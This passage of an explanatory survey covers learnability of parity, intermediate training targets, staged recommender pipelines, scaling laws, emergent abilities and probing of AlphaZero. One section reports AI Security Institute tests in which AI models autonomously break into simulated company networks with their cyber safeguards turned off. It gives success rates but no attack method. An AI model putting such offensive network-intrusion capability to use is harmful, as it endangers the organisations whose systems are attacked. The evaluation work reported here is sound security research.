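where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. With 30 digits, 2^d is about a billion. In their experiment, a network made no progress beyond guessing at around that length.

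The examples contain enough information to identify which digits count, so the obstacle is the training method. Each example is in effect an equation about those digits, and Gaussian elimination, an algebraic method, can solve the equations with a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

If the parity depends on every digit and the designers know it, they can build the running total into the network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network, which reads one digit at a time and reuses the same weights, can solve this version. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves that without this built-in structure, the number of training steps a network with one hidden layer needs to learn even whole-string parity grows exponentially with the number of digits. The proof assumes ordinary random starting weights and some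 random noise in each training step. Such a network can compute the parity of 50 digits with 51 hidden units, so the difficulty is in training rather than size.

### What labels for the steps contribute

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that intermediate targets can remove this obstacle. In their version of the problem, half the digits count toward the parity. The training data include the parity of pairs of those digits, then of groups of four, and so on up to the whole set. With these labels, the number of training steps needed grows only polynomially, which means no faster than a fixed power of d.

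With 32 digits, there are about 601 million ways to choose the 16 that count, but only 496 possible pairs. A label that depends on one pair is therefore much easier to learn. Wies and colleagues tested this on a transformer the size of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. It learned the 32-digit task easily with intermediate labels, but without them it had learned nothing about the task after more than 2 million training steps.

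The proof extends to every yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Any such calculation breaks down into simple logical operations, and a network can learn it efficiently if the training data include the result of each operation. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these tasks are impossible to learn efficiently from final answers alone. A major limitation of the positive result is that labeling every operation requires already having a program that does the calculation.

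Mistakes can also accumulate when the network has to rely on its own intermediate results. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. For fifty steps with an error rate of 0.1 percent each, the chance of a wrong final answer would be at most 5 percent.

Intermediate labels also helped in a less artificial test by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Each example was a set of small images, each showing a line sloping up or down. The task was to decide whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. One network processed the images and a second combined its outputs. Training with only the final answer as a target worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When the first network also learned from the correct slope of each line, 2,500 steps were enough. Both cases used the same architecture,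 so the extra targets explain the difference.

### Examples and computation

These results mostly concern the computation needed for training. Dividing a task can have a much smaller effect on the number of examples needed. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) studied a learner that must discover a rule for producing the next symbol, which the task applies T times in a row. If the examples show every step, the number needed does not depend on T. If they show only the last symbol, the number may stay constant, grow in proportion to T or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the kind of rule. A chain of 100 steps might therefore need about 100 times as many examples as a single step, but not 2^100 times as many. The analysis does not count the time needed to find a rule that fits the examples, and that search is what makes parity so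 hard.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning. Rewarding only outcomes requires at most polynomially more data than rewarding each step, provided the data cover the relevant sequences of steps well enough. Data from a model that has never tried a useful step lack this coverage.

Learning the steps can even be wasted effort. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a task whose first step is hard to learn but whose final answer is always the same. Learning to predict only the answer requires no examples, while learning the first step may require many.

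### Training modules separately or together

In *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017), Tobias Glasmachers argued that end-to-end training ignores useful information when engineers have already divided a network into parts. He stacked small modules, each of which had to pass on one of ten symbols through a layer of four units. A single module was easy to train. Each additional module made joint training take about ten times as long, and with five modules, eight out of ten runs had failed after a billion gradient calculations.

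He also built a planner for a robot that had to choose five moves in advance on a small board. One module learned how the board worked, and another chose the moves. Training them together succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot ended up turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but never reached the goal. Each module learned reliably when trained alone.

Glasmachers acknowledged that his examples were contrived and that he had no general replacement for end-to-end training. His stacked modules also lacked the shortcut connections that helped AlphaGo Zero's developers train dozens of layers together, so the tenfold growth may not apply to modern networks.

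Separate training can also fail where joint training works. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a parity task that no single layer of a network can represent. If each layer trains alone on the final answer, its gradient is zero on average and it learns nothing. Training all the layers together succeeded in small experiments. Splitting the training helps only if each part has a target it can learn.

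### Testing parts for very rare failures

An earlier argument for dividing a task concerns safety testing. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), both of whom worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, considered self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*. These cars must fail extremely rarely. To tell whether a system fails once in a billion cases or twice as often, engineers need to test roughly a billion cases, and training the system may take far more.

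Suppose instead that an accident requires three separate failures to happen together, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are nearly independent, the probability that all three occur is about 1.3 in 10^18. By Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's formula, about 16 million test cases without any of the three failures would support this figure with 95 percent confidence. Testing the complete system directly would take on the order of 10^18 cases.

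The saving depends almost entirely on the assumption that the modules fail almost independently. If heavy snow can disable the camera and the radar together, the real risk could be much closer to one in a million. Checking the assumption would require examples of simultaneous failures, which the tests lack. The argument also assumes that the car almost never fails when all its modules work.

### How a fixed first stage loses the best item

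In that design, one working component is enough to prevent an accident, but in a recommender's staged pipeline, every stage must keep a good item for the user to see it. Suppose a service wants to maximise viewing time. Its first stage keeps the two videos the user is most likely to click, and its second stage picks the one with the longest expected viewing time. All the figures are invented.

| Video | Click probability | Minutes watched after a click | Expected minutes |
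|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| D | 0.10 | 3 | 0.30 |

The first stage keeps A and B, and the second picks B, worth 1 minute. C is worth twice as much but never reaches the second stage. Both stages do their jobs perfectly, but C is lost because they have different goals and the first discards it before the system considers how long people watch it. Even with the right goal, the first stage could discard C by underestimating its value. Keeping three videos would save C here but would give the second stage, which needs more computation per video, 50 percent more work.

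*Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) showed that a learning strategy that is nearly optimal for a single stage can keep losing value at a constant rate when two stages each use it separately. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) proved that training the retrieval models independently can leave the whole system no better than random recommendations. This is a worst case, and dividing the items better among the retrieval models reduced the problem.

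A test outside recommendation illustrates how much an early stage can limit accuracy. *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection* (2026) describes a system that classifies text in three successive steps. It got all three right for 71.7 percent of 1,321 examples. The first step caused 19.6 percent of the failures, or about 73 of 374, and the later steps caused the rest. Even with perfect later steps, accuracy would have reached at most about 94 percent.

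Engineers can reduce these losses without merging the stages. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* proposes training all the stages on the probability that the right items pass every stage. If one stage gives such an item a low score, training pushes up the item's score in that stage and in the others. Single-model recommenders such as OneRec go further and train retrieval and ranking together.

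### Where intermediate steps can come from

Intermediate steps can make an otherwise hopeless task learnable, but badly chosen ones can rule out the right answer, so it matters who or what supplies them. People do not have to write them all. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, the network learned from a target that search produced for every move, as well as from the result of the game.

A language model can pick up intermediate steps from its training text. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity with 50 digits. A quarter of the examples showed the running totals and the rest gave only the answer. After about 10 million examples, the model's most probable answers were still no better than guesses. Reinforcement learning on a small number of further examples then raised accuracy to 100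 percent, and the model began to write out the totals.

The reason is that the model had learned both ways of answering. Out of 100 sampled answers, about 25 included the running totals and were correct. The other 75 were guesses, of which about half were correct, so answers with totals made up 25 of the roughly 62 correct answers, or 40 percent. If training keeps only correct answers, the share with totals rises from 25 to 40 percent in the first round, 57 percent in the second and 73 percent in the third. In these experiments, the model's most probable answer included the totals once their share passed about a third. People had already put the method in the training data, so reinforcement learning only had to make it more frequent. The same may be partly true of DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

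Easier problems can take the place of written steps. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a model that must follow one of two chains of links to its end and is rewarded only for naming the correct end. If it starts far from the end, an untrained model wanders between the chains and finishes at either end about equally often, so the reward contains almost no information about individual steps. If it starts close to the end, a correct step is much more likely to earn the reward. They proved that a simple transformer efficiently learns to follow the chain if training includes enough of these easy cases, and that learning would take exponentially long without them.

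They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family on systems of equations. The table gives its accuracy on problems at difficulty level 15.

| Training problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| Levels 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model did better on the hardest problems after practising only on easier ones than after practising only on the hardest. Very easy problems alone were not enough. Nobody showed the model the intermediate steps, but people chose the mixture of problems. Absolute Zero automates part of that choice by rewarding a model for proposing tasks of useful difficulty.

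Other work reduces the number of labels or removes them later. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) shows that a learner that chooses which intermediate results to request can need fewer labels than one that sees every step. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) starts with all the steps of a parity calculation and removes them in stages, until the network calculates in its layers and gives only the answer. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024), a simplified transformer learns parity in a single update if each step starts from correct earlier results. It can also learn while building on its own earlier results if it uses additional data to check them for consistency.

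### Where the assumptions differ from practice

Parity is an extreme case because partial knowledge of it does not improve predictions. In chess, counting the pieces predicts the winner better than chance, and also considering king safety can improve the prediction. Gradient training can build on such partial successes, so the difficulty of parity does not show that chess or recommendation needs expert-written steps.

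The proofs of difficulty also have technical limits. Several allow an adversary to choose tiny errors in the gradient, or assume that each step averages the gradient over all the data, whereas real training uses small random batches. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 result does not prove that training on random batches must fail, because the right algorithm can recover the parity from such gradients. Specially constructed networks can do this, though ordinary ones still fail in experiments.

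The theorems showing that dividing a task helps learning assume that correct labels for the steps are available. Outside artificial tasks, such labels may be hard or impossible to define, as DeepSeek found when it tried to reward individual reasoning steps.

Another result, the no-free-lunch theorem, shows that if all possible ways of labelling the data are equally likely, every learning method averages 50 percent accuracy on unseen yes-or-no cases. People sometimes cite this as evidence that every task needs its own method, but the average consists mostly of problems with no pattern to learn, and it applies to expert-designed methods too. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, argue that real data share enough regularity for one general method to work on many tasks. As evidence, they turned tables of clicks and airline delays into images and showed that networks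 designed for photographs could learn from them.

Engineers cannot use any of these theorems to predict which practical tasks need intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues left that question open, along with whether a few labelled steps could help as much as a number that grows with the length of the input.

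## Measurements of how performance grows with computing power and data

Developers can't work out from theory how good their next system will be, but they can sometimes estimate it from measurements. They train a series of small systems, record how performance changes with computing power, model size or data, and fit a curve to the results. They then extend this curve, called a scaling law, to larger systems.

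### What a fitted curve predicts

Most scaling laws are power laws. The simplest form is

error = a · C^(−α),

where C is the computing power used for training, and a and α are the numbers that fit the measurements best. With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11 percent. Another cut of 11 percent takes another tenfold increase. Halving the error takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

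Some error always remains, because no model can know exactly which word a writer will use next or what a person will click. Researchers therefore often add a floor, E, to the formula:

error = E + a · C^(−α).

Suppose the error is 2.2 and the floor is 1.7. Ten times the compute cuts the 0.5 above the floor by 11 percent, so the total error falls to about 2.15, a reduction of 2.5 percent.

Such a curve predicts the average error of a larger system with the same design and the same kind of data. It doesn't show which tasks the system will be able to do. It also doesn't predict when systems will reach a given level, since that also depends on budgets and new ideas. The pattern may not hold outside the measured range.

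### Playing strength in games

For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex gets harder on larger boards under the same rules, and an existing program plays it perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9. The whole project needed only about 500 hours of training on gaming graphics cards.

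The curve had the same shape on every board. The networks played no better than at random until compute reached a certain amount, after which the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute and then levelled off at perfect play. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Curves fitted to small boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones included more board sizes.

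Jones summarised the slope as a rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games, though a slope of 500 points implies 70 percent. A simple lottery gives almost the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws has a two-thirds chance of winning. Jones suggested that training might similarly give each player a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, but treated the similarity as a possible coincidence.

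More training compute can also replace search during play. On the 9-by-9 board, ten times as much training let a network play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, for example 30 simulations per move instead of 450. Jones had expected that gaining strength through search would take less compute than gaining it through training. His explanation for the near-equal exchange was that search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them.

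More search per move can make a trained network much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small chess network rated about 2,400 with 64 searches per move and 3,251 with 100,000. If the two ratings are comparable, the network gains an average of roughly 270 points for each tenfold increase in searches. The gains eventually level off. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted Jones's search measurements with a curve that can bend, and accurately predicted the later points from the earlier ones.

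The ratings rose smoothly, without the jumps Jones had wondered about when a network discovered a key insight. A smooth rise can still hide the fact that a particular skill was learned late, as ladders were in AlphaGo Zero's training.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, connected these Elo curves to the power laws in other fields. They gave each player a strength γ, so that player 1's expected score against player 2 is γ₁ / (γ₁ + γ₂). An Elo rating is 400 times the logarithm of γ. If the rating rises by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, then

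γ is proportional to C^(c/400).

A straight line in Elo is therefore a power law in playing strength. In the board games Connect Four and Pentago, the exponent for compute was 0.55, equivalent to 220 Elo points per tenfold increase. The trend continued until the networks came close to perfect play. The best network size for a given amount of compute also followed a power law, growing about fourfold with each tenfold increase.

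However, when Neumann and Gros tested the networks on positions labeled by perfect or near-perfect solvers, accuracy was a poor predictor of how playing strength would grow. Recommender companies face a similar problem, since results on recorded data can differ from results with live users.

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that larger networks got better at checkers and the African board game Oware up to a point, and then got worse. In these games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so some late positions appear very often in training. The largest networks improved on those positions but got worse on early ones, which matter more for winning. These networks had not reached perfect play, because Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. Someone who had measured only the smaller networks would have predicted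 further improvement.

The choice of performance measure also affects whether a curve can be extrapolated. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, tested this at Google DeepMind on two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not follow a predictable curve, because the points a game awards do not track learning evenly. They therefore compared every pair of trained players on the same set of levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the line predicted results at up to 100 times as much compute.

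| Study | Game | Elo gain for ten times the training compute | Expected score against a player with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 500 | 95% |
| Neumann and Gros | Connect Four, Pentago | 220 | 78% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Starpilot | 241 | 80% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Craftax | 224 | 78% |

The slope has to be measured for each game and type of network, since no one could have predicted from the rules of Hex that it would be 500 instead of 220. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that scaling laws exist for every environment. In Craftax, the best model size rose overall as compute increased, but it fell temporarily along the way. They connect this drop to a known problem in reinforcement learning, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on another.

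An Elo gain does not always matter in practice. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that chess engines may keep gaining Elo against one another for many more orders of magnitude of compute, but they can already beat any human.

### Scaling curves for recommenders

Meta's older recommenders gained little from extra compute, but Zhai and colleagues report that the quality of their sequence model followed a power law over a thousandfold range of training compute, up to roughly the amount used for GPT-3. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) reports that the new model kept improving up to 1.5 trillion parameters (weights), while the older kind stopped improving at around 200 billion.

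Learning directly from the sequence of a user's actions seems a more likely explanation than Meta's particular network design. *Scaling Recommender Transformers to One Billion Parameters* compared that design with a standard transformer. Both models learn this way, and they got similar results, although the one with Meta's design had about 1.5 times as many parameters.

*LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta study, varied the number of layers, their width and the length of the user's history in a model that ranks advertisements. In the model that responds to live requests, ten times as much compute for the sequence part of the network reduced the prediction error by 0.238 percent when it went into longer histories, 0.106 percent when it went into more layers, and 0.091 percent when it went into wider layers. Meta considers a reduction of 0.02 percent large enough to affect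 revenue.

Total compute predicted improvement poorly when a model's depth and width were out of balance. A model with two very wide layers used 1.6 times as much compute as one with eight narrower layers but improved less than half as much.

The gain from adding layers also depended on the model's inputs. Going from one layer to four reduced the error by 0.07 percentage points when the model received only identity codes, and by 0.118 points when it also received descriptions of each item's text and images. Xiong and colleagues call these content descriptions a "prerequisite" for scaling, but adding layers reduced the error even without them.

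Meta divided the task of ranking advertisements further, adding a stage to its pipeline so that it could use a larger model without slowing the service. The larger model processes a user's long history in the background and stores a summary, which a small model uses when it ranks advertisements. The larger model uses more than 45 times as much compute on the history as the small one. About half of the improvement in the larger model carried over to the final ranking. In live tests, the whole system increased conversions, such as purchases after seeing an advertisement, by 4.3 percent.

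#### Different tasks, different ceilings

Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, measured how Netflix's recommender improved between 2 million and 1 billion parameters, leaving out its embeddings and output layers. They kept the data and tests the same and changed only the size of the network. Their score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right title, so a model that always put it second would score 0.5. For each kind of task they fitted

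P(N) = P₀ − (N/N₀)^(−a),

where N is the number of parameters and P₀ is a ceiling. The gap below the ceiling shrinks as a power law. Suppose the ceiling is 0.60, the current score is 0.50 and the exponent a is 0.3. A model ten times as large would halve the gap and score 0.55, and the next tenfold increase would bring it to 0.575.

The fitted ceiling was 0.311 for predicting long-term taste and 0.604 for short-term interest. The largest model had almost reached the short-term ceiling, so Netflix could expect little further improvement on that task from size alone, while predictions of long-term taste could still improve. The third task depended mainly on timing and on which titles were available. Its fitted ceiling was 1.075, which is impossible because the score cannot exceed 1. Fitted ceilings can therefore be wrong, and the researchers attribute this one's excess to estimation error. Curves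 with a ceiling fit the data better than straight lines did, but part of that advantage comes from the extra adjustable number in their formula.

A ceiling also applies only to a particular objective and set of data. Netflix sometimes stores a model's suggestions and shows them later. In a simulation, a 24-hour delay reduced the score for short-term interest by 31 percent. This loss would not appear in the scaling curve, and a bigger model would not necessarily fix it.

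Results were also uneven at LinkedIn, where *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that enlarging the part of the model that reads a user's history stopped helping beyond a moderate depth if the other parts stayed the same size. With more training signals, extra compute was better used on the part that compares the history with each candidate.

The choice of training data can change both how fast error falls as data grows and the floor it approaches. In *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on artificial data about items and users' behaviour. They cite an earlier project, PLUM, in which a model with 3 billion parameters did not consistently beat one with 900 million, and they blame biased and uninformative logs for such failures. On their artificial data, error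 above the floor followed power laws with exponents from about 0.15, for matching items to descriptions, to 0.59, for predicting sequences of user actions. At those rates, ten times as much data removes 29 percent of the error above the floor for matching and 74 percent for predicting actions. Adding data about which items appeal to the same people lowered the floor for user actions from 0.95 to 0.66. These curves measure how well the models predicted artificial data, so they don't show how much real recommendations would improve.

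#### Predicting the effect of a change

By November 2026, Meta researchers had turned scaling curves into a method for choosing between designs. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, made more than 40 changes to three kinds of recommender, including changes to the data, the network and the training method. In nearly every case the error still followed

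error = a · N^b · D^c,

where N is the model's size, D is the amount of data, and b and c are negative. Every change had its own values of a, b and c, so the general shape stayed the same but the curve itself had to be measured again.

The curves of two models' error against compute can cross, so a change that looks harmful in small runs can help in larger ones. Suppose the old model's error is 1.00 in the smallest run and falls with an exponent of 0.05, while a changed model's error starts at 1.03 and falls with an exponent of 0.07. With ten times the compute, the old model's error is 0.891 and the new one's is 0.877. Chen and colleagues saw such a crossing when they added film genres to the text given to a version of Meta's language model Llama, which made its recommendations worse in small runs but better in the full one. Adding genres made a Qwen model's recommendations worse at full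 scale, so the benefit did not carry over between models.

Their method trains the changed model at several scales, from a tenth to half of full size, fits a curve to the results and estimates the chance of a worthwhile improvement. The five runs together use about 55 percent of the compute of a full run. The method worked well in their tests, but going from half to full scale increases compute only about fourfold, a much shorter extrapolation than the hundredfold one in the video games.

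With genres added to the input, the error of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters no longer followed the power law. The researchers suspect that the genres, which made the input about 30 percent longer, were too much for such a small network.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI popularised scaling laws for language models in 2020. They found that the error in predicting the next piece of text fell as a power law with model size, data and compute, over several orders of magnitude. Their exponent for compute was about 0.05, as in the example above. They recommended using most of any increase in compute to train a larger model, and less of it to train on more text.

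In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate. They used the formula

error = A · N^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E,

which has separate terms for a model that is too small and for training data that are too few. To test their recommendation, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but had learned from only about 300 billion tokens. The two had used similar amounts of compute. The earlier law had described real measurements, but many developers had followed its advice and built models that were too large for their data.

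### The dispute over sudden abilities

A falling average error does not show when a model will be able to do a particular task. In 2022 Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, listed abilities they called emergent, which were absent in smaller language models, present in larger ones, and could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, small models scored close to zero, but accuracy rose sharply beyond a certain model size.

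Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo at Stanford replied in 2023 that the scoring method often creates the jump. If the right answer is 5,679, an exact-match test gives both 5,678 and 12 a score of zero. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores of GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. They also found that more than 92 percent of the supposedly emergent abilities on a large set of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit.

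Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models did no better than guessing on several tests until their general prediction error fell below a certain value, and that this threshold remained even under smoother scoring. The parity task shows that such a delay is possible in principle.

By 2026 researchers were choosing their measures with this problem in mind. At Netflix, Xu and colleagues avoided scores with a cut-off because they can make smooth gains look abrupt, and Zheng and colleagues used Elo because raw game scores were uneven. A smoother score makes progress easier to predict, but a user may care only about whether the whole task succeeds. It is still unclear whether anyone can predict when a model will go from rarely to usually finishing a task.

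On long tasks, a steady improvement in accuracy per step can produce a jump in the completion rate. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. At 99 percent per step, the probability is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. The next table assumes that the error rate per step follows a power law with an invented exponent of 0.5.

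| Compute | Errors per step | Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 96.8% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 85% |

A developer who knew the success rate per step could have predicted the last column. One who tested only whole tasks would probably have seen the first model fail a dozen times out of a dozen, which would have left nothing to extrapolate from. In real tasks the steps differ in difficulty, and a model may notice and correct its mistakes. Learning to do this could raise the success rate much faster than this calculation suggests.

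### A hacking test with no successes, then no failures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. One test was a 32-step attack that AISI estimated would take people 20 hours. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If all steps had been equally difficult and any failure had ended the attempt, a 30 percent completion rate would imply about 96 percent success per step and an average of 18 completed steps. The actual average was a little higher, so the calculation is a reasonable first approximation.

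The change was more abrupt on AISI's hardest test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) counts 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth was stopped by an unrelated technical fault, and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network had stronger security than the earlier one, and AISI had not planted a way in, but both Astra models found routes without human help.

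The conditions also favoured the attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave it a head start. Its success rate against a defended company could therefore be much lower than in this simulation. These conditions matter less for comparing the three models if all were tested under the same ones.

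Small numbers of attempts also exaggerate the contrast between "never" and "always". A model with a 5 percent chance of success would fail 12 times in a row more than half the time, and 12 successes out of 12 are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. An increase from 5 to 78 percent would still be very large, but on a task with 50 independent steps, the success rate on each step would only have to rise from about 94 to 99.5 percent.

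Other tests of the same two generations found large but less abrupt gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success in one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 percent with GPT-6 Astra. In a set of challenges on real software and hardware, success rose from 14 to 63 percent at the easy level and from 17 to 39 percent at the hard level. Neither model solved any of the hardest problems. AISI's test probably fell in the range where this improvement changed whether the whole attack succeeded. That change matters more to a company that depends on such attacks failing than whether the underlying skills grew gradually.

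The measured rate of AI progress can change quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too. A trend over time combines the effects of more compute, better training and new methods, so its slope can change when any of them does.

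### Curves and individual improvements

Progress in hand-written systems came from changes that people could name and date, such as Deep Blue's bonus for rooks on files about to open and the many rules in Stockfish's test archive. Records of these changes show exactly what improved, but they can't be used to predict what the next useful rule will be or how much it will add, because somebody has to think of it first.

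Hand-written programs also get stronger on faster computers, because they can search more deeply. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites measurements of Elo against compute that include older, hand-written chess and Go programs. But extra compute did not add knowledge to these programs' evaluation functions. A program with no term for bishops of opposite colours would still lack one on a faster processor, whereas a learned system can find new features when it gets more data and a larger network.

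Many small improvements can add up to a smooth trend, so such a trend doesn't prove that progress came from compute alone. Stockfish's last four major releases brought similar reported gains, although each combined different changes to the search, the network and its training.

Learned systems also depend on individual improvements that people devise. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* attributes most of the progress across five rounds of training to successive changes in the network, the generation of games and the efficiency of training. In *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, Ding, Course and colleagues at Meta (2026) made performance rise 5.3 times as fast with training compute as in the original design, a gain that a curve fitted to that design could not have predicted. Among other changes, they combined each item and the user's action on it into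 one entry instead of two. This halved the length of the history and, because standard attention compares every entry with every other, cut that part of the computation to about a quarter. They also limited which entries the network compares and ran some layers on only part of the history.

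## Inspections and attacks: what learned systems know and where they fail

A fitted scaling curve can predict how strong a game program will be on average. Predicting its next move in a particular position is a separate problem, and so is predicting its behaviour in unusual cases, such as positions that almost never came up in training. A program that wins 97 percent of its games could still lose every game in which a certain rare pattern appears.

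Deep Blue's engineers could look up every pattern in its evaluation function and the value attached to it. They still could not work out its next move by reading the function, because the move depended on a search through billions of positions. A trained network has no readable list of patterns. Anyone with its weights can run it and see which move it picks, but explaining the move or predicting a failure takes experiments. Researchers have decoded networks' internal values, altered them, and trained opponents to find positions that a network handles badly.

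### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

Probing tests whether a network's internal values contain a concept that people already have. Researchers record the values in one layer for many positions, then train a simple formula, the probe, to predict the concept from those values. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed many versions of the network saved during a million-step training run.

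Their probe was a weighted sum,

estimate = w · z + b,

where z is the list of 16,384 values in a layer, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. To train it, they needed the true value of each concept in up to 100,000 positions from human games. Many of these values came from the separate terms of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation. The researchers programmed another 116 concepts themselves.

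For concepts with a numerical score, McGrath and colleagues measured success by r², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average. Suppose three positions have king-safety scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the probe estimates 0.2, 1.0 and 1.6. Its squared errors add up to 0.2, and guessing the average, 1, each time would give 2, so r² is 0.9. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could itself calculate king safety from the positions of the pieces. They also penalised probes that used many of the network's values, and compared the results with probes trained on the raw board.

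Stockfish's overall score was hard to recover during the first 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps onward, r² was above 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers. AlphaZero had never seen a human game or Stockfish's formula, so it had learned much of the same information by playing itself. But some concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard to recover at any stage. Others, including threats, were easiest to recover in early layers and harder in later ones, perhaps because the network used them as intermediate steps. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a grandmaster-level transformer, from up to 85 percent accuracy in early layers to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper ones.

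McGrath and colleagues also measured how well Stockfish's concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material became predictive at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000. Standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. AlphaZero learned chess in an order closer to a human beginner's than AlphaGo Zero did Go, where it learned ladders surprisingly late.

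The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, compared games between successive versions before he saw these measurements. He noticed that the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions. The version at 32,000 steps evaluated material well but still underestimated attacks on the king, which the version at 64,000 steps evaluated better. His description broadly agrees with the measurements, although it is based on one expert's reading of 100 games per pair of versions.

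### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people might lack. They searched for directions in the network's internal values that separated the line of play AlphaZero chose from lines its search had rejected. They kept a concept only if a weaker network could learn it from examples and it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

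The researchers then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, who each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles. The players first solved some puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones, by between 6 and 42 percentage points.

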